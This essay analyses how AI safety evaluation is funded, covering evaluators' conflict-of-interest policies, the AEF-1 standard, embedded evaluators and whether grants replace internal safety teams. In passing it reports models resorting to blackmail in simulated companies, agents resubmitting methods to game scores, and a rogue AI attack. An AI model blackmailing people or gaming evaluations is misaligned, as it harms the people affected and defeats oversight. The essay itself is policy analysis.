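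The tobacco comparison fits the sponsors' aims much less well. Cigarette makers wanted research that cast doubt on the danger of their product. Many of the charities that fund AI safety exist because their donors think AI could be extremely dangerous, and some developers say so too. Anthropic has paid fellows for research showing that leading models, including its own, would sometimes resort to blackmail in simulated companies, and it published the results.

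AI developers may still gain from the findings. Evidence that models are dangerous can suggest that they are powerful, which may impress customers and investors. It can also support restrictions on open-weight competitors, or rules that large companies could afford to follow more easily than small ones. A developer might therefore welcome research showing that AI is dangerous but that a careful company can manage the risk. It would have more reason to dislike a finding that its own safeguards don't work, or that nobody can build the next model safely.

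Any funding effect in AI safety may be hard to detect by counting the studies that find danger, because a company's supporters and its critics could both cite the same alarming result as evidence for their view. A better measure would be how often sponsored studies find the sponsor's safeguards adequate, compared with independent studies of the same safeguards.

Drug research is probably a closer match for AI than tobacco research. Drug companies sell products that can be very useful, know more about them than anyone else, and pay for much of the testing. Their studies are usually competent, but favour their products somewhat more often than independent studies do. Medicine has found partial remedies that AI could copy, such as making researchers register a trial before it starts so that they can't hide an unwelcome result. An AI evaluator could similarly publish its list of tests, with any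 dangerous details removed, before it sees the model.

Nobody has published records showing that an AI developer chose safety grants to protect itself in court, as tobacco companies did, so we shouldn't assume that any has. But we can't rule it out either, because the public learned what the tobacco lawyers were doing only after leaks and lawsuits, decades after the council began making grants. Until then, an outsider would have seen a board of respected scientists and a long list of universities.

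## How nonprofits and evaluators decide whether to take developers' money

Evaluators have to decide what money they will accept before they can be sure why a company is offering it, and several have published their rules. METR refuses money from AI companies, Apollo Research charges them for its work, and Transluce is willing to take their money if the funding is made public.

### The written policies

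The table compares METR's account of its funding with Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* (updated November 2026). Apollo has published only some details of its internal policy, so its full rules may cover more.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants from developers | Has accepted none | Refuses them from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Allowed; none in 2025 |
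| Fees for evaluations | Has accepted none | Generally asks for the market rate; never depends on the result | Allowed if disclosed; none so far |
| Free model use | Accepts a significant amount | Not covered in the published norms | Allowed; disclosed in the research that uses it |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them | Not covered in the published norms | Allowed; 38% of revenue in 2025 |
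| Staff with shares or other interests | Reduces conflicts where possible | Keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off its evaluation | Does the same for significant interests, including those of a spouse or dependant |
| Disclosure | Names many donors; reports conflicts it could not remove | Publishes its main rules | Publishes the share of revenue from developers and their employees; reports conflicts with each evaluation |

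Other organisations mix these approaches. Epoch AI takes large donations and also does paid work for developers. Redwood Research has large grants from Coefficient Giving but has also investigated an incident for OpenAI. The University of Oregon accepts both gifts and sponsored projects. A university can survive the loss of one sponsor more easily than a nonprofit with 35 employees can, though a professor whose laboratory relies on that sponsor may not be much more secure.

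### Refusing the money

The main advantage of METR's approach is that readers don't have to work out whether a payment affected a report. METR also says independent funding has let it choose the most promising research. Its best-known finding, described on its donation page, is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years. A developer paying for tests of its own model would have had little reason to commission a study of the whole industry.

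METR was previously open to gifts from developers' employees, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Its stricter rule has become expensive to keep, because Anthropic's employees have since pledged billions of dollars in shares to charity. The money METR turns down could have paid for more staff, and it competes for researchers with companies that pay very high salaries.

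An evaluator that refuses companies' money needs other donors. METR's named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. A technical assistance contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. The donors are varied, but the list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on any one of them.

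Donors can have their own ties to developers. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. It found no evidence that his job had directly influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters.

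METR's refusal also has an exception for free tokens, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens for testing a company's model are much like the access to accounts that any auditor needs, but tokens for engineering are closer to a donation because they save METR money on its own work. Running the 50-step task priced earlier 10,000 times would cost about $41,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, even with caching. METR could clear up most of the doubt by publishing the value of the tokens it receives from each company.

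No funding rule can remove personal ties. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it worked from Constellation's research centre alongside some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but it would have the same problem if a government provided all its funding.

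### Charging a fee

Apollo believes evaluators should be paid fairly and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. Fees can grow with the work. If a developer releases ten models a year instead of two, an evaluator that charges for each can hire more people, whereas a charity with a fixed grant has to choose which models to skip. Fees also make companies pay for the testing of their products, which leaves donors' money for research that no company would buy.

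A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can stop hiring it. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the outcome, which protects the report it is writing, but the developer can still decline to order another. Financial auditors face this problem too, but they are less exposed to it. The law requires listed companies to hire an auditor, so a company that dismisses one has to find another, and a large accounting firm has thousands of possible clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and most of their outside testing is still voluntary.

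If an evaluator earns 30% of its income from one developer and finds a serious fault in that developer's new model, the developer could pay the bill in full and then not renew the contract. This would break no rules, but the evaluator might have to lay off staff, and its competitors would probably notice.

Apollo's ban on other grants from its customers is a sensible extra protection, since a company could otherwise reward a favourable report with a donation. But the ban doesn't clearly cover indirect money. Apollo has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which both companies gave money. The grant fits the rule's wording because neither company awarded it directly.

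In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving the charity that had sponsored it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Apollo said this was the best way to pursue its mission of reducing extreme risks from AI. It can now raise money from investors, which should help it grow faster than it could on donations alone.

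Investors usually expect a return, though, and a company with few potential customers has a reason to keep them happy. Apollo's norms, published two months before it announced the change, rule out investment from companies it evaluates, but not from someone who also owns a large stake in one of them. Being a public benefit corporation is weak protection by itself, since OpenAI's for-profit company is one too. Apollo could reassure readers by naming its main investors and publishing the largest share of its revenue that comes from any one developer.

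### Accepting money and disclosing it

Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings, not directly from the companies. Transluce says it would also accept money from developers themselves, including fees, but never from a funder that wanted editorial control or tried to forbid a line of research.

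This approach lets Transluce use money that METR has to refuse, and shows readers how much Transluce depends on it. Transluce would lose almost a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving. Readers can take that into account when Transluce reports favourably on Claude, though it is probably less of a concern when Transluce criticises Claude. Transluce also promises to disclose relevant funding from a developer's immediate competitors, which would matter in a harsh report on ChatGPT.

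The percentages depend on Transluce's definitions. It counts donors as developers' employees only if they worked for the company when they gave. The 32% would exclude an engineer who left Anthropic with $10 million in shares and donated some of them a month later, and it would also exclude an early investor. But Transluce treats the OpenAI Foundation as part of OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot get around the rule by giving through the foundation.

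Anthropic matches some employees' pledges three for one, so a gift that an employee recommends may come mostly from the company's shares. Transluce doesn't explain in its policy whether it would count such a gift as the employee's or Anthropic's.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. An evaluator that depends on donations from Anthropic's employees has just as much reason to avoid upsetting them after it publishes the percentage of its funding they provide. Few readers will check the funding policy behind a test result, and those who do have no reliable way to work out how much less to trust the result. Transluce's rules limit the conflicts themselves by keeping conflicted staff off evaluations and barring the organisation from holding shares in AI developers. Neither rule helps much if the whole organisation needs the same donors.

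### The AEF-1 standard

Policies like these are hard to compare because each organisation chooses its own definitions. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published a shared standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist.

Under AEF-1, a developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The AEF-1 checklist includes, for example, a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor. METR included a completed checklist with its Frontier Risk Report. Transluce's policy allows paid evaluations and is meant to satisfy AEF-1, so the standard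 apparently permits fees.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has large loopholes despite being about 19 pages long. Its question about employment covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time, so it misses someone who left the developer last month or hopes to join it next month. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

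Bak-Coleman cites two cases in which the checklist didn't record an evaluator's ties to a developer. One member of METR's team for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the correct answer to the checklist's question was still "No". Someone who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

These cases show a fault in the checklist more than an attempt to hide anything. Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussions is METR's own disclosures, and the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would arguably cover both people. But a checklist is supposed to catch what a busy or biased person leaves out. The Forum could easily fix this part by adding questions about the past four years and about job offers.

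Competitors are a harder problem because AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under test but doesn't expressly forbid control by its rival. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an interpretability company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

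The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for such cases. A panel member with a tie to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let someone with a tie to a competitor explain a technical point but not decide on the conclusions.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as a reward, and that it lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could require disclosure of those stakes. It can do little about future access, because a standard for evaluators doesn't bind the developers that grant it.

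### The Forum's open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum addressed the companies more directly in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026. More than 200 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter followed public calls by leaders of several developers for outside evaluators to work inside their companies.

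The signatories want developers to use several evaluators with different expertise, give them access like that of senior staff, and let them publish with only limited redactions. Their conditions on money are stricter than AEF-1's ban on control by the developer. They say a frontier developer shouldn't own or govern an embedded evaluator, pay it according to its findings, or have other significant commercial business with it. The evaluator should also be confident that its funding will continue after an unflattering report.

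The condition about continued funding is the hardest to meet for an evaluator that charges fees. A contract that the developer can decline to renew would not meet it, however fair the fee. A five-year contract with payments fixed in advance might meet it, as might a charity's promise to replace any income the evaluator loses after a critical finding.

Some signatories run organisations that could win this work, including Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. They may benefit if developers hire more evaluators, but they are also asking for rules that would limit what their own organisations could accept.

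### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

On the same day, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting firm Accenture, an arrangement that seems to fail one of the letter's conditions. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and its staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

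Anthropic's $1 billion share averages $200 million a year, far more than any developer is known to have promised for outside evaluation before. Some of it may not be fees, since building capacity could also include training and tools. Accenture will presumably have to earn a return on its own $1 billion, perhaps by selling evaluations to other companies.

Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said in the same announcement that money from a pooled fund or a government would be better, but that neither exists yet. That is a fair reason not to delay the work. But Anthropic could have separated paying evaluators from choosing them without waiting for its competitors, by giving its $200 million a year to an independent administrator and letting the administrator hire the evaluators.

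The larger conflict comes from the rest of Accenture's business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. TechInformed reported that the group includes engineers who build Claude into clients' systems. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were also due to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment.

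Accenture therefore uses Claude, advises other companies on using it and evaluates whether it is safe. Being a customer may help, because Accenture has its own reasons to want faults found and knows how businesses use the model. But a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt the part of Accenture that helps clients adopt it. Accounting firms once had a similar conflict. The energy company Enron paid its auditor large consulting fees, and after Enron collapsed, a 2002 US law banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

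In October, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Losing Anthropic's fees would be unlikely to threaten a company as large as Accenture, which is an advantage over a small nonprofit. Accenture's operational independence is more doubtful, given how many of its developers were due to use Claude Code. Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping Faculty's evaluators separate from its Claude business and publishing how much it earns from each.

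On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four smaller, specialist assessors, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz praises the choices but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The group could be useful for studying whether payment affects evaluators' conclusions, because METR takes no money from AI companies and Apollo generally charges. If OpenAI gave both the same question and evidence, outsiders could compare their conclusions. Dozens of such comparisons might reveal a funding effect, although a single one would prove little.

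### Separating the payer from the choice of evaluator

A developer has power over an evaluator it hires because it pays the evaluator and decides whom to hire next time. The table shows how other arrangements would divide these two powers.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer under test | The developer | It can hire someone more lenient next time |
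| Voluntary pooled fund | Several developers, perhaps with charities | The fund's administrator | Donors can stop giving |
| Compulsory levy | Every developer above a certain size | A regulator or independent body | It needs a new law |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer, at a price fixed in advance | An independent body | It may pick someone without the right skills |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | A government | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

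A pooled fund is the easiest of these to start. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes one with an independent operator, which would also ease concerns about competitors breaking antitrust law by working together. To qualify, evaluators would need a record of testing models and good internal security. The article cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute originally managed. But the developers' own industry body took over that fund less than two years after its launch, so independent management may not last.

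A levy would stop companies from leaving the fund or cutting their contributions because they disliked a report. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about $27 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 0.1% levy would raise about $108 million a year from those two companies. Legislators would have to define revenue carefully, because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. The evaluators' total budget would still grow with the industry's revenue.

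There is good evidence from pollution auditing for assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers choose them. Economists led by Esther Duflo ran an experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

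The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A measurement of chimney smoke is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. A lottery among AI evaluators would work best for standard tests that several organisations can run well. For unusual questions, an independent body would have to choose an expert, perhaps from only two or three candidates.

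*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) combines several of these ideas by proposing a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation objects that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This is slightly too strong, because the UK AI Security Institute also tests models with public money, but it is true of much of the evidence developers publish.

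Governments could do more of the testing themselves. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has favoured federal support for independent auditors while the government builds its own capacity as a backstop. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers instead, because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet and a market could attract people to invent them. Licensing might well bring in money and talent, but if developers could choose any licensed verifier, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient, so the regulator would have to be willing to revoke licences.

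The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A company might use a narrow certificate to reassure customers about dangers that nobody had tested for. Changing who pays wouldn't prevent that. Unless a law also guaranteed access, a developer could still turn away an evaluator funded by a levy and chosen by lottery.

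## Whether outside research replaces safety work inside the companies

A developer's own staff have to fix the faults an evaluator finds, no matter who pays the evaluator. Funding outside research could therefore backfire if the developer used it as a reason to employ fewer of these staff. Outside research would then be a substitute for internal safety work the company would otherwise have done. It can also be a complement, making the employees' work more valuable.

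### One grant, two outcomes

Suppose a developer has 20 safety researchers who each cost $1 million and work 48 weeks a year. A researcher needs six weeks to find a fault in a model and six more to fix it. The developer then gives $2 million to a university laboratory, which finds ten faults a year but has no power to fix them.

| | Safety researchers | Yearly cost | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
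| No grant | 20 | $20 million | 80 |
| Grant paid for with new money | 20 | $22 million | 85 |
| Grant paid for by cutting two jobs | 18 | $20 million | 77 |
| Grant, but no safety researchers | 0 | $2 million | 0 |

The laboratory and the employees complement each other. The laboratory's reports save the employees six weeks per fault, but would be useless without employees to fix the faults. If the safety budget doesn't grow to cover the grant, however, the company fixes fewer faults than it would have without it. The laboratory would have to find 16 faults a year to make up for the two lost jobs. The $2 million announcement would look the same to outsiders whether or not the budget grew.

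### Evidence from corporate research

Companies in other industries have long decided how much research to do themselves and how much to buy. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm can't recognise or use outside knowledge unless it already knows a good deal about the subject, and that it gains much of this ability as a by-product of its own research.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could buy the ability to use outside knowledge by hiring consultants or new staff, because much of what employees know about how their company works is unwritten and learned only by working there. They quote a defence of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which held that researchers needed freedom to try new approaches but also had to stay close to the company's problems. They also warned of "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving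 field may no longer understand it well enough to notice what it is missing.

OpenAI's Fast Grants fit this theory. After the superalignment team closed in May 2024, grantees may have kept sending useful results to a company that had lost many of the people best able to use them. But the theory is about commercial innovation, where a firm usually wants to use what it learns. A developer could understand a safety finding and still ignore it because acting on it would delay a product.

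The much-cited *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2006) concluded that internal and bought-in research are complements. The figures below come from the November 2003 draft, *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy*, which used a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturers. Of the 269 firms with complete data, 66% did their own research and also acquired technology from outside, for example by licensing it or hiring away skilled staff. These firms made 20.5% of their sales from products they had introduced or substantially improved in the previous two years, about seven percentage points more than the other firms.

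Buying technology helped firms that did their own research more than it helped firms that didn't, which was the test for complementarity, and the difference was statistically significant. But the comparison depends partly on the 6% of firms, about 16, that reported neither activity. They did slightly better than firms with only one, which makes buying technology without internal research look harmful. Most of the 16 had bought equipment or picked up knowledge informally, so they weren't a reliable comparison group.

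The survey also covered firms at only one point in time, and well-run firms may be more likely both to do the two kinds of research and to sell new products. Cassiman and Veugelers acknowledged that their data couldn't prove that the two kinds of research complement each other. They found that firms that relied more on universities and research institutes for information were more likely to combine the two, which is mildly encouraging for AI safety. Still, sales of new products are a poor measure of whether a company makes its products safe.

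### Which work outsiders can take over

Replacing internal safety work with outside research does the most harm when only employees can do that work. The table sorts some common safety tasks by who can do them.

| Task | Who can do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Watch how an unreleased model behaves in daily use | Employees, or outsiders embedded with them | Nobody else has the model |
| Trace a fault to the training data | Mostly employees | Developers rarely share the data |
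| Delay a release or stop a training run | The company, unless a government intervenes | Outsiders have no authority |
| Test public models, study open-weight ones, develop theory | Either | Access to unreleased models matters little |
| Judge whether a company's safety claims are true | Outsiders with deep access | Employees have a stake in the answer |
| Investigate a serious accident at the company | Both, reporting separately | Employees know the systems, and outsiders are more credible |

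*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a good example of work that needs insiders. While a limited group inside the company was using a model built for very long tasks, OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, and before restoring it for some people, it designed new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole task. A university group could have designed similar tests if it had known about the failures, but it couldn't have observed them or paused access to the model.

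The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why a company also needs outsiders. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that two independent research firms published their own technical reports on the same day as OpenAI. Many readers would have doubted OpenAI's account of its own failure if it had been the only one, and a larger internal team would not have changed that.

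Independent reports still leave the decisions to the company. Nolan (2026) reported on 25 July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, that some experts thought OpenAI might have crossed its own limits. The experts could only raise the possibility, because OpenAI decides what those limits require.

### OpenAI's closures and its outside programmes

OpenAI is the main case for people who suspect substitution, because it has repeatedly closed or reorganised safety teams while paying for outside work.

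| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside programmes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Superalignment team at work | $10 million in Fast Grants announced |
| May 2024 | Superalignment team closes | Fast Grants paid during the year; no second round known |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team closes | None announced that month |
| February 2026 | Closure of Mission Alignment team reported | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project |
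| April 2026 | No closure known | Safety Fellowship announced |
| July 2026 | Safety and research merge under one executive; Preparedness team reportedly split up, which OpenAI disputes | None announced that month |
| September 2026 | No closure known | Fellowship begins; $5 million offered for research on teenagers |

Outside research does not appear to have replaced OpenAI's internal safety work in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI announced the Fast Grants while the superalignment team was still at work, and is not known to have announced another alignment grant for 21 months after the team closed. Inside and outside work declined together, which would be expected if they were complements or if the company had lost interest in both.

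The internal decline also had causes unrelated to grants. OpenAI had publicly promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had available in 2023. Half a dozen sources told Fortune that the company never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, had fallen from about 30 to 16. He told Fortune (2024) that people were "individually giving up". The figures are one critic's estimate, but he describes employees leaving of their own accord rather than a company handing their work to universities.

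The events of 2026 better fit the suspicion that outside research is replacing safety work inside the companies. News that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team came in the same month as its Alignment Project grant. On 6 April, OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship hours after The New Yorker described the closure of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. According to The Next Web, when the magazine's reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing".

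OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had a different job from the superalignment team, although The Next Web calls it the successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the newer team promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. All seven of its employees moved to other teams. OpenAI probably lost less technical research when it disbanded the team than the team's name suggests.

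OpenAI denies that outside research replaces its own safety work. When it announced the Alignment Project grant, it said it would continue that work, according to Business Today. It described the fellowship as a way to support independent research and develop new talent. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, defended the July merger by saying safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026).

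Research on other firms gives Chen's argument some support. Cohen and Levinthal thought that when a field changes quickly, a firm should have many employees in contact with outside ideas instead of relying on one gatekeeper. The Bell Labs argument also supports keeping researchers close to the product. But safety staff sometimes have to argue against a launch, and this may be harder if their boss is also responsible for research progress. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the merger was the second of its kind in under two years.

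What happened to the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is less clear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two sides agree on much of the new arrangement, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree mostly about whether people spread across several groups still count as a team.

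### Why the dates don't prove substitution

Some overlap between closures and grants would be likely even if they were unrelated. From December 2023 to November 2026, OpenAI made about eight announcements of outside funding or evaluation, and it had closures or major reorganisations in four of those 36 months. If the announcements had fallen at random, the chance of at least one landing in the same month as a closure or reorganisation would be about 60%. The fellowship's timing is more striking because it was announced within hours of a news story about closures, but those closures were old.

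Preparing to sell shares to the public could also explain both the closures and the grants, since it gives a company reasons to simplify its management and to look responsible. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of ethics and safety systems among those who left in the summer of 2026, but it also lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so much of the turnover may have been unrelated to safety.

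The outside programmes were also too small to replace what OpenAI lost. The $7.5 million for the Alignment Project would have paid the superalignment team's staff for roughly four to seven months, at the $500,000 to $1 million per person assumed earlier. The fellows also lack internal access, so they can't study unreleased models as employees do.

Even a small programme can substitute for an internal team in public relations. When journalists ask about a closed team, a company can point to its fellowship, and few readers will know how different the two are. This could reduce the pressure to rebuild the team even if no money moved from the team to the fellowship. The timing of the fellowship announcement is better evidence of this kind of substitution than of a shift in funding, though it is far from proof of either.

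### Anthropic as a contrast

Anthropic's outside programmes grew quickly over the same period, and the company is not known to have closed a major safety team. Some of the outside work made its internal safety work more valuable. For example, the fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks became part of the company's safeguards.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is another example. A fellow, Chen Yueh-Han, led the study, working with an Anthropic researcher and one from the University of California, Berkeley. One experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Few universities could have obtained such a model, and Anthropic might not have done the study so soon without the fellow.

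But substitution is hard to rule out at Anthropic too. The company doesn't publish the size of its safety teams, so outsiders can't tell whether their share of its staff has fallen as it grew. Fellows often work on employees' ideas, and without the fellows Anthropic might have hired more permanent researchers to do the same projects. Still, the contrast with OpenAI shows that a developer can expand its outside programmes without visibly dismantling its safety teams.

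### When people move

Staff who change jobs make both effects harder to measure. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), OpenAI's internal capacity weakened and Anthropic's grew, but the number of safety researchers at frontier developers stayed the same.

Safety researchers move between companies and nonprofits, which changes how many work in each. When a company funds an outside fellowship and then hires the fellow, the funding adds to its internal safety staff. A researcher who leaves a developer for an evaluator brings knowledge of the company that outsiders can't easily get. This knowledge goes out of date as the models change, and confidentiality agreements may limit its use.

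If ten safety researchers left a developer to start an evaluation firm and the developer then hired that firm, the developer's internal safety spending would fall and its outside spending would rise, even though the same people might be doing much the same tests. They would probably be freer to publish an unwelcome result, but less able to get the model fixed before its release.

### When AI agents do the research

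All of this assumes that people do most of the research. Chen and colleagues tested how far AI agents could take over one part of it: training models to stop misbehaving in ways that existing tests can measure. They chose ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour and checked the model's scores, then tried again.

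The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 human researchers, averaging two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average, according to Anthropic. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

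The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each in API fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, though this excludes the cost of the chips used for training.

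If these results hold more widely, paying for extra people will matter less, and computing power and access will matter more. Anthropic has released the agents' software, so a university can use it on open-weight models. But the experiment closest to real development needed the unfinished version of Opus 4.8, so an outside group couldn't have run it, even with excellent researchers and unlimited credits for public models. In that experiment, agents running on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

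Automation could therefore encourage a developer to replace both its employees and its grantees with its own AI agents. This would be risky for problems that are hard to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

People outside the company could be especially useful for checking what the agents produce. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of those 39 became a reported result, but a model might share blind spots with the copies of itself that it is checking. An independent group could repeat the review with a different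 model and people it chose, if the developer gave it the full records.

### Data that would settle the question

To tell whether outside research is replacing internal safety work, outsiders would need yearly figures for each developer's safety staff and computing, with product monitoring listed separately from research. They would also need to know how many people left and where they went. Totals alone could mislead, because a safety team can grow while its share of a fast-growing company shrinks.

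Developers would also have to publish how much they paid outside researchers, not just how much they promised, and which budget the money came from. If a developer took a grant out of its safety budget and then dropped planned internal jobs on the same subject, the grant would most likely have replaced internal work. There would be much less reason to suspect this if the money was added to the existing safety budget and hiring went ahead as planned.

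If outside research complements a company's own safety work, the effect would show up in release decisions. For each new model, a developer could list the serious outside findings it received before launch, who considered them, and whether it retrained the model, added a safeguard or delayed the launch in response. Some entries would have to stay secret for a while, but an embedded evaluator could check them and the company could publish them a year later.

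There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study like the Belgian one, but the records could still be revealing for a single company. If OpenAI received 30 serious findings in a year and changed its plans after 12 of them, its outside programmes would be helping its own staff. If it changed nothing, more grants would probably do less good than giving someone inside the company the authority to act on the findings.
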